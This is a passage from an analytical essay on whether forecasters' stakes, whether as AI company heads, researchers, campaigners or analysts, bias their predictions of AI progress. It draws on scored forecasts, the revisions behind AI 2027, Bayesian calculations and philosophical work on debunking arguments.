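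The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates around 2050, but for a much more demanding milestone than the staff's, so the two sets of dates are not directly comparable. The panel forecast when most panellists would agree that a commercially available system could beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks that don't require physical work. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

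A single brilliant discovery in chemistry would satisfy the first question but barely affect the answer to the second. Someone could expect AI to deserve a Nobel Prize by 2030 but not to outperform the best tax lawyers, translators and architects at an acceptable price until 2050.

The panel's medians also assume that the milestone is reached before 2100. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. To find the date by which the overall chance reaches 50%, we need the year when the conditional chance reaches

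0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%.

The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between the two gives about 2057. This is a rough calculation because it combines medians from different questions, but it shows how much an easily overlooked condition can change a date.

Comparisons within the panel are safer. The institute asked everyone when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Many of the experts work in AI, so they have more to gain from its importance than the superforecasters do. If that stake were the main influence on their dates, the experts should have given earlier dates than the superforecasters, but they gave later ones on both questions.

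The forecasts of AI company heads differ from the panel's much more than the median forecasts within the panel differ from each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". But the company heads also see systems that the panel can't, so the gap alone doesn't show whether they are promoting their products or describing them.

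Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own review shows how hard such independence has become, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, with human researchers directing and checking the work.

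### Economists and stock analysts

Economic forecasters answer the same question repeatedly and work for employers with different interests, which makes the effect of incentives much easier to measure. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum considered forecasters whose employers reward them for publicity as well as accuracy. The publicity goes to whoever turns out to be right, and forecasters who gave the same answer share it.

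Suppose that ten forecasters all believe there is a 60% chance that the economy will grow by 2% and a 40% chance that it will grow by 3%. Nine of them predict 2%. If the tenth agrees, their expected share of the publicity is

0.60 ÷ 10 = 6%.

If they predict 3% instead, they have a 40% chance of getting all the publicity. So a forecaster who wants publicity should predict an outcome they think is less likely, even though they have the same information as everyone else. Laster and colleagues found the expected pattern in twenty years of American growth forecasts. The forecasters whose predictions were furthest from the average tended to work in the industries where publicity mattered most.

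The incentive to stand out would spread AI forecasts over a wider range rather than push them all earlier or later. Most people predict the 2040s, so an author can stand out by saying 2027 or by saying never, and whoever turns out to be right will be famous.

Owen Lamont found in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) that economists made more extreme forecasts as they became older and better established. The tests of age in AI forecasts would miss an effect like this because they check whether older authors give earlier or later dates on average. If some older authors moved towards 2030 and others towards 2200, the correlation with age could remain near zero.

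Stock analysts resemble the leaders of AI companies more closely, because their employers often profit from optimism. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik (2003) followed the careers of analysts who forecast company earnings. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, so were the optimistic ones. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when an analyst's firm had helped to sell the shares, and also during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

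Firms can get optimistic forecasts without changing anyone's mind by promoting analysts who are already optimistic. The senior ranks then fill with people who sincerely believe their forecasts. An AI company could get the same result by promoting people who believe in its plans.

Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) found that analysts whose firms had helped a company sell shares gave it more favourable recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth than analysts at other firms did. Their forecasts of the company's earnings, which could soon be checked against its accounts, were not generally higher.

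If the same is true of AI forecasts, a financial stake should affect predicted dates for AGI more than predictions of next year's benchmark scores. Researchers could test this by asking company staff and equally well-informed outsiders for both predictions. If the two groups differed only on AGI dates, that would suggest incentives have more influence when nobody can check the answer soon, although the staff might also know more about long-term plans.

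## Have forecasters with a stake been less accurate?

Since early 2025, people with a stake in AI have forecast its progress about as well as other people, and sometimes better. AI improved faster than superforecasters, the public and most AI experts expected, while company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early. But some of the leaders' boldest dates were clearly wrong. A period of fast progress also favours anyone who tends to predict early dates.

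### How bias would show

Researchers can check AI forecasts against events once the predicted dates have passed, as they do with stock analysts' earnings forecasts. If motives distort forecasts, the errors should lean toward what the forecaster wanted. In that case, AI should arrive later than enthusiasts predicted and sooner than people who dread it predicted. Large errors alone don't show bias, because someone who is ten years too early half the time and ten years too late the other half is inaccurate without leaning in either direction.

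One outcome isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster was biased or well informed. Suppose an executive says a milestone is two years away and an outsider says six. If it takes three years, the executive was one year too early and the outsider three years too late, so the executive looks well informed. If it takes eight, the executive was six years too early and the outsider only two. Who looks biased depends on how fast the technology developed. A fair test therefore needs many questions, from periods of slow progress as well as fast.

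### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders' predictions were mostly slightly too early, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to interpret the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

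The table gives some of his comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income extended over a full year.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
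| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
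| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected higher scores than most other forecasters, but his forecasts were still much too low. He predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came within three points of that more than three years early. His forecast of six hours for task length seems to be on track. He may have been too optimistic about revenue; his median forecast was $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026.

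Todd has a stake in this result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. His admission that he was too cautious also supports that argument. But other people can check the scores, and his explanation of his errors doesn't involve any motive. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024. He couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

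### When AI would solve a famous problem

AI researchers made a much larger error about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054.

Less than two years later, in September 2026, a model at OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids break down, as described in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude.

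Anthropic had a lot to gain from the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it, because the company was about to sell shares to the public. But the proof is 17 million lines of code that anyone can check by computer. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the joint statement certifying the proof, which the communities behind the checking software issued a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code.

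The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late, although their field benefits when AI looks promising. The wording of a survey question can move forecast dates by decades, so the exact figure means little. But even if a different wording had halved the predicted wait, the median would still have been too late, at about 2039.

Mathematicians were surprised too. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026) that he had never thought he would see even that in his lifetime. The Maes-Garreau law predicts the opposite, that people expect such advances while they are still alive.

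Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau made a bolder prediction in 2024, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. His prediction failed, but it was still much closer than the survey, because a different OpenAI model solved one about nine months after his deadline.

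### Experts and superforecasters

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an older comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, but neither side changed the other's views much. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

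The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the progress AI went on to make.

| What AI achieved | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
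| Its score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios:

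2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The results would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models helped with all four tasks, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

The experts may have known more about AI, or they may simply have been more optimistic about their own field. The tournament's climate questions suggest that optimism played some part. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

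In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Two fields are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with people entering a field because they expect it to advance.

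Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, and overall they showed no bias in either direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the dates AI researchers gave for 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with events six years later, and the magazine judged the dates about right on the whole.

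### Forecasters who expected AI by 2030

People who warn about AI also have a stake in early dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

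Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a test of cybersecurity skills (62% forecast, 82% actual) and one of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). If a wish for early dates had inflated these forecasts, we would expect more of them to be too high.

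Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Respondents also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey was several months out of date, which probably explains part of the error. But even if they had tripled the correct starting figure, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

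They made one error in a direction that campaigners might want. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *AI 2027*, which also warns about AI, made a similar error. In an August 2026 review, the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, says its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though it suspects that it chose a poor measure. People who worry about AI may hope that the public will soon share their concern, or may overestimate how much others think about a subject they themselves work on every day.

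### Dates that failed

People with a stake look worse in lists of famous predictions. Jessica Taylor (username jessicata), who called short timelines a scam in 2019, found in *2025 in AI predictions* that most of the predictions about 2025 in her list overestimated progress.

Todd reached the opposite conclusion about much the same period, largely because he scored different forecasts. His came from panels and surveys, which ask every participant about measurable quantities such as test scores. Taylor collected striking public statements, often about sweeping changes, and she warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. One person on her list predicted that within six months an AI agent called Manus would be good enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs.

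Elon Musk's forecasts of AI smarter than any human have repeatedly been too early. In July 2020 he predicted it in less than five years, a deadline that passed in July 2025. In 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor rates this mostly false, although AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", which gives him until the end of 2026. In August the AI Futures Project was still waiting for a much lesser milestone, a system so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

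Dario Amodei said in March 2025, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." Taylor rates this "False in the relevant sense" as of September 2025, but readers disagreed about what he had meant. If he meant every line of code produced anywhere, a simple program that generates useless lines could make the statement true. Taylor thinks code that large technology companies put to use would be a better measure, and she expects that AI wrote less than 90% of it at the time. One reader linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even at Anthropic.

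Amodei's company, Anthropic, will soon face a harder test. In 2025 it wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A reader of Taylor's list pointed out that this doesn't commit the company to predicting Nobel-level discoveries by then, because it describes systems that can work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and such discoveries take years.

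Forecasts driven by fear have also missed their dates. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, said in 2025 that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive that year. Taylor rates this prediction as likely false.

Critics have a mixed record. Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with Brundage, but he was wrong about Schmidt's forecast. Taylor was too cautious in 2023, when she predicted that AI would keep failing at word puzzles that people find easy. She writes that she underestimated its progress.

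Early dates are more likely than late ones to end up on a list like this, because the late ones have not yet had time to fail. The survey's 2054 date for mathematics would still have looked reasonable in August 2026.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* is easier to score than most warnings because it describes events month by month. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

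The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year away would take 13 to 17 months. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, though even it underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also projected that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

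FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds other parallels. The scenario described an AI that became good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported much the same about its Mythos model in April 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed later dates to the original project, admits that nobody can properly measure how many details of a story came true. The 70–90% figure has a similar weakness because it depends on which measures the authors include and how they combine them.

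How forecasters revise their dates is a different kind of evidence. If a stake determines someone's date, we would expect them to ignore evidence against it, or to change it only when the change suits them. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates of the project's two best-known forecasters. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

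| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025, which was awkward because they had recently published a scenario with 2027 in its title. Newspapers reported that they had delayed the end of humanity, often by comparing the year they had once thought most likely with their new median, which is a different measure. Wanting to keep their cause urgent would have given them a reason to leave the dates alone.

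They moved the dates earlier again in April 2026 and gave reasons that others can check. The length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half months as they had estimated earlier. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must handle before it can replace programmers, from three years of human work to one.

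Lifland's earliest forecast is unusual because he had corrected for other people's bias. In 2021 he generally assumed that people interested in AI and its dangers leaned towards early dates, and his own median was 2060. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median to about 2050. In 2024 his forecast moved by another three years, which he attributes partly to spending time around people who expected AI sooner.

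Other forecasters changed their dates in the same direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts. Most of them moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, including Amodei, who has a company to promote. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People with such different interests probably changed their dates in the same direction because they had seen the same evidence, though they also read one another's forecasts.

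The tracker leaves out most of the people whose motives critics question. FutureSearch notes that famous people in AI seldom give specific dates and rarely update those they give. It also had to stretch its definition of AGI to include some of the forecasts, so Amodei's revision is only rough evidence that company leaders will revise their forecasts against their own interest.

Honest revisions should also be hard to predict. Someone who knows that next year they will change their forecast to a later date should change it now. Kurzweil's dates for longevity escape velocity have mostly moved later, as we would expect if he had started out too hopeful. Kokotajlo's date for AI moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, so his original forecast can't have suited a wish for early AI.

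Some insiders have publicly argued for later dates. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in October 2025 that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". He expected that making AI agents work would take a decade. Within six months, coding agents had improved enough that Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward.

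### Inside information

Company leaders see new models before anyone else, so their accuracy could come from knowledge, from a bias that happened to point the right way, or from both. Because of this early access, outsiders sometimes treat their views as evidence. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to company researchers' expectation that AI would soon automate research, reasoning that if nobody inside the companies expected this to happen by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

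Insiders can also misjudge what they see. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. A METR study measured a speed-up of 4–20%, although METR thinks that figure is too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of a twofold speed-up.

The staff's answers may still be useful for measuring a trend. Over seven months, their estimate rose from 1.25 times normal speed to 4 times. The part above normal speed therefore grew by a factor of

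(4 − 1) ÷ (1.25 − 1) = 12.

If the staff had doubled that part in both surveys, the exaggeration would cancel out and the growth would still be twelvefold. The method fails only if they exaggerated more in the second survey, which could happen if enthusiasm inside the company was rising.

Forecasters outside the companies can slant their estimates too. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose their numbers before looking at the results, although Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before he chose some of his numbers. Since August 2026 the group has also forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so if a government slows AI down, a late arrival will no longer be clear evidence that the group's dates were wrong.

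### Benchmarks and human-level AI

Nearly all of these scores are for forecasts of benchmarks or revenue, and nobody has yet been able to score forecasts of human-level AI itself. Two people can agree about next year's test results but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the tests measure less of what matters. According to Epoch AI, this explains much of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that AGI is decades away.

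Forecasters who expected AI to affect the wider economy slowly have been more accurate than those who expected slow progress on benchmarks. Todd notes that he and most others predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Someone could therefore have greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath and still turn out to be right about when human-level AI will arrive.

The 2022 tournament is little help in judging the accuracy of longer-range forecasts. Its superforecasters expected an AI to be able to pass a demanding Turing test and several other tests by 2060, and its experts expected this by 2046. The AI experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with 1% from superforecasters, but only five AI experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions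 and their views on long-term risks.

### Slow decades and fast years

The earliest predictions put human-level AI too soon, the opposite of the error in most recent ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looked at the six public predictions from before 1980 in its cleaned collection. All six predicted human-level AI in less than 30 years, which would happen less than 2% of the time if early and later authors chose from the same range of horizons. All six dates had passed by 2010 without human-level AI.

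The researchers who answered the 1972 poll gave a median estimate of 50 years, or 2022. That was still too early by most definitions, but it was more cautious than the public predictions and much closer. During those decades, people who leaned towards late dates would have looked well informed, as people who lean towards early dates do now.

Someone who knows nothing about AI could have predicted human-level AI "twenty years from now" every year since 1960. If it arrives in 2030, their 1960 forecast was 50 years too early, their 2010 forecast was exactly right and their 2025 forecast was 15 years too late. A critic would call this person a wishful thinker if they scored only the early forecasts, and a sceptic if they scored only the recent ones.

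## Does an author's motive make a forecast unreliable?

An author's motive is a reason to trust their forecast less, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. The more likely the author was to give that date even if it was false, the weaker the forecast is as evidence. If they would have given it regardless, the forecast is no evidence for or against AI arriving then. Motives matter less when readers can check the calculation behind the date.

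### The genetic fallacy

The usual objection to questioning motives is that it commits the genetic fallacy, the error of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the argument that smoking bans are suspect because Nazi Germany had one. The argument fails because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and researchers would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

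It is a mistake to dismiss Kurzweil's figures on computing power because he hopes to live forever. His hope doesn't affect how fast computers were in 1990, which anyone can look up.

Often, though, people have no such evidence. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an online essay, uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can check all the positions the machine considers before a move, so people's trust in the move depends on understanding how the program searches. If they found a bug in the search, they would have good reason to stop trusting the machine's moves, although any particular move might still be the best one.

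In philosophy, a "debunking argument" challenges a belief by pointing to what caused it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* sets out a form with two premises. The first is that some process would have made us hold the belief whether or not it was true. The second is that anyone who learns this should give the belief up. For example, if a virus made people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous, those who learned they were infected should stop relying on that belief, but they would have learned nothing about whether sunlight is dangerous.

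The Maes-Garreau law could support an argument like this only if a wish to survive would have led the author to the same date regardless of the evidence. A wish that merely drew them into AI research, where they learned things outsiders don't know, would not be enough.

### When a cause is a reason for doubt

Nearly every belief has some cause unrelated to whether it is true. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* points out that people raised by flat-earthers would think the earth was flat, which is no reason for the rest of us to doubt that it is round. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) says he would not believe that David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, but that doesn't make the date doubtful.

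White also questions whether a belief's suspicious cause gives any more reason for doubt than the fact that well-informed people disagree. Suppose AI researchers are evenly split over whether human-level AI will arrive by 2040. In one case, their answers follow no known pattern. In another, most who say yes own shares in AI companies and most who say no don't. On White's view, researchers in the second case have no more reason to doubt themselves than those in the first. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, disagrees, because such a pattern makes it more likely that people on both sides reasoned their way to what suited them. That seems right if the researchers owned the shares before they formed their views, but those who already expected AI soon may have bought shares for that reason.

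Worsnip gives the example of a billionaire who becomes convinced that income tax is theft. The billionaire's arguments may be sincere and sophisticated, but it would be quite a coincidence if unbiased reasoning had led him to the belief that suits his finances. The coincidence is harder to accept if many of his beliefs suit him. By this standard, a single forecast date that suits its author is weak evidence of bias. A series of revised dates that all fall within the author's expected lifetime, like Kurzweil's for longevity escape velocity, is somewhat stronger evidence, but not proof.

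Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince them, but the researchers then reveal that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way, and won't say which half. A participant can't cite how compelling the data were as evidence of having been in the other half, because that relies on the judgement in question.

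An enthusiast who has longed for the Singularity since childhood is in a similar position, and can't settle the worry by pointing out that the Singularity really is near. But the mere possibility of bias is no reason to distrust a forecaster. Vavova notes that the researchers who ran the experiment have no reason to worry about their own beliefs, even though anyone could in theory have been primed at some time. There has to be some evidence that people in the forecaster's position tend to lean one way, as there is for stock analysts whose firms help to sell the shares. The evidence is much weaker for authors who might want to live to see AI, since their ages are almost unrelated to the dates they predict.

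A motive can also make a belief unjustified even when the evidence supports it. In *Skepticism Motivated*, Carter and McKenna imagine Rae, who irrationally trusts only French mapmakers. She ignores three pieces of good evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same three from a Frenchman. They deny that her new belief is justified, because she accepts the evidence based on the mapmaker's nationality rather than the quality of the evidence.

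An enthusiast who names the right year for AI because they hoped for that year is much like Rae, and their success would be a poor reason to believe their next forecast. A reader without Rae's prejudice can still use the three pieces of evidence she found, but should also look at the Italian maps, because Rae threw out everything that wasn't French.

### Forecasts that show their working

Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions by method. Some authors reason from causes, extend a trend or compare AI with similar technologies. Others rely on their standing as experts, so readers have to trust their judgement. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012, nearly all predicted dates for human-level AI relied on the author's judgement.

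Many forecasts combine judgement with a model. Kurzweil's includes a trend in computing power that anyone can check. But he also groups biological evolution and technology under a single law, and Armstrong and Sotala note that the main evidence that this law is accurate is his own expertise. A reader who suspects his motives can accept the chart of computer speeds without accepting the law.

Motives can affect even a published model through its assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that needs only effort and money from work that needs a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long routine work will take, at least on someone else's project, but it is very hard to predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem that needs one was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive once computers match the speed of the brain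 treats AI as routine work. An author who hopes for AI soon may find that assumption natural, and the calculations based on it can still be correct.

Omissions are harder to detect than bad assumptions. Worsnip describes people who look only for evidence that is likely to support what they want to believe, but who may then judge that evidence fairly. If a forecaster did this, someone who checked the calculation would find nothing wrong with it.

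Expertise may not protect forecasters from motivated reasoning. Carter and McKenna cite research in which politically knowledgeable people were more likely than others to judge arguments by their political beliefs, perhaps because they were better at finding flaws in unwelcome ones. They also cite some evidence that experts don't do this with questions directly in their field, but the date of human-level AI may not fall in anyone's field. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI have had almost no such feedback. A chip designer with a financial stake therefore deserves more trust about next year's chips than about when human-level AI will arrive.

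### How far a biased forecast should change a belief

A simple calculation shows how much weight a forecast deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is coming soon, and then a forecaster says that it is. What matters is how much more often the forecaster says "soon" when it is true than when it is false. If they say it 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of

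(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 43%.

The table repeats the calculation for three other forecasters. The last column shows what the reader should think if the same forecaster says "late" instead.

| Forecaster | Says "soon" when true | Says "soon" when false | Belief after "soon" | Belief after "late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Partly biased | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
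| Fully biased | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Perverse | 60% | 90% | 14% | 50% |

The fully biased forecaster says "soon" nine times out of ten whatever the truth is, so the reader should still put the chance of early AI at 20%. The forecast would be evidence that AI is far away only if the forecaster said "soon" more often when it was false than when it was true, and a wish for early AI would not normally have that effect. People who dislike hype sometimes treat an excited forecast as such evidence anyway.

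The partly biased row also describes a forecaster whose bias the reader merely suspects, like a participant in Vavova's experiment who has a 50% chance of having been primed. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be informative or fully biased. If AI is not coming soon, the chance that they say "soon" anyway is

0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 90% = 60%,

and the reader's belief should rise to 27%. An even chance of complete bias removes about two-thirds of the forecast's effect, but not all of it.

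A forecaster who is partly biased toward early dates deserves more attention when they say "late" than when they say "soon". Their "soon" multiplies the odds of an early date by only one and a half, while their "late" divides those odds by four. The same reasoning applies when people with an interest in early dates move their own dates later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in 2025.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real forecaster. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, because without them there is nothing to calibrate against. Complete bias is probably rare, judging by experiments on wishful thinking, in which wishes usually moved people's probabilities by a few points and did not make them ignore the evidence.

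### The symmetry problem

Readers who reject every forecast from people with a stake as fully biased keep their starting belief about when AI will arrive, and their own hopes and fears may have shaped that belief too. The next table shows how much their conclusion then depends on where they started.

| Starting belief | After "soon" from an informative forecaster | From a partly biased one | From a fully biased one |
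|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 20% | 43% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 50% |

Someone who wants AI to be far off can keep their estimate at 5% by calling the forecaster biased, just as an enthusiast can keep theirs at 50% by calling sceptics biased.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines when it is fair to discount an opinion because the person who holds it may be biased. He borrows the example of a music contest in which a man who insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten turns out to be Aksel's father. Parents tend to overrate their children, so other listeners can discount what he says. But they should also consider anything that might counteract the bias, such as professional training as a contest judge. They also need to be free of the bias themselves, because otherwise the argument counts against their own opinion, as it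 would for Kirsten's mother.

Psychologists have found that we notice bias much more readily in others than in ourselves. We judge other people by their behaviour but judge ourselves by looking inward, where bias usually leaves no trace. Ballantyne compares this to flying a small plane at high altitude, where a pilot who is short of oxygen can feel clear-headed. She needs an oxygen detector, because if she rechecked her fuel calculation she would be using the same oxygen-starved brain.

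Disagreement itself makes people suspect bias. In one study that Ballantyne describes, American and Canadian students considered the US president's judgement more self-interested if they opposed the invasion of Iraq than if they supported it. In other experiments, people sometimes expected more bias in others than there was. A reader who finds a forecast date absurd and immediately attributes it to the author's shareholdings could be making either mistake.

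Ballantyne concludes that we should hold many controversial views less confidently, because we can't dismiss our opponents as often as we would like. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) considers grey cases, in which a belief has a suspicious cause that is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi treats such a cause as a reason to inquire further. Most AI forecasts are probably grey cases. Almost everyone has some stake in when AI arrives, so excluding people with a motive would leave almost no forecasters.

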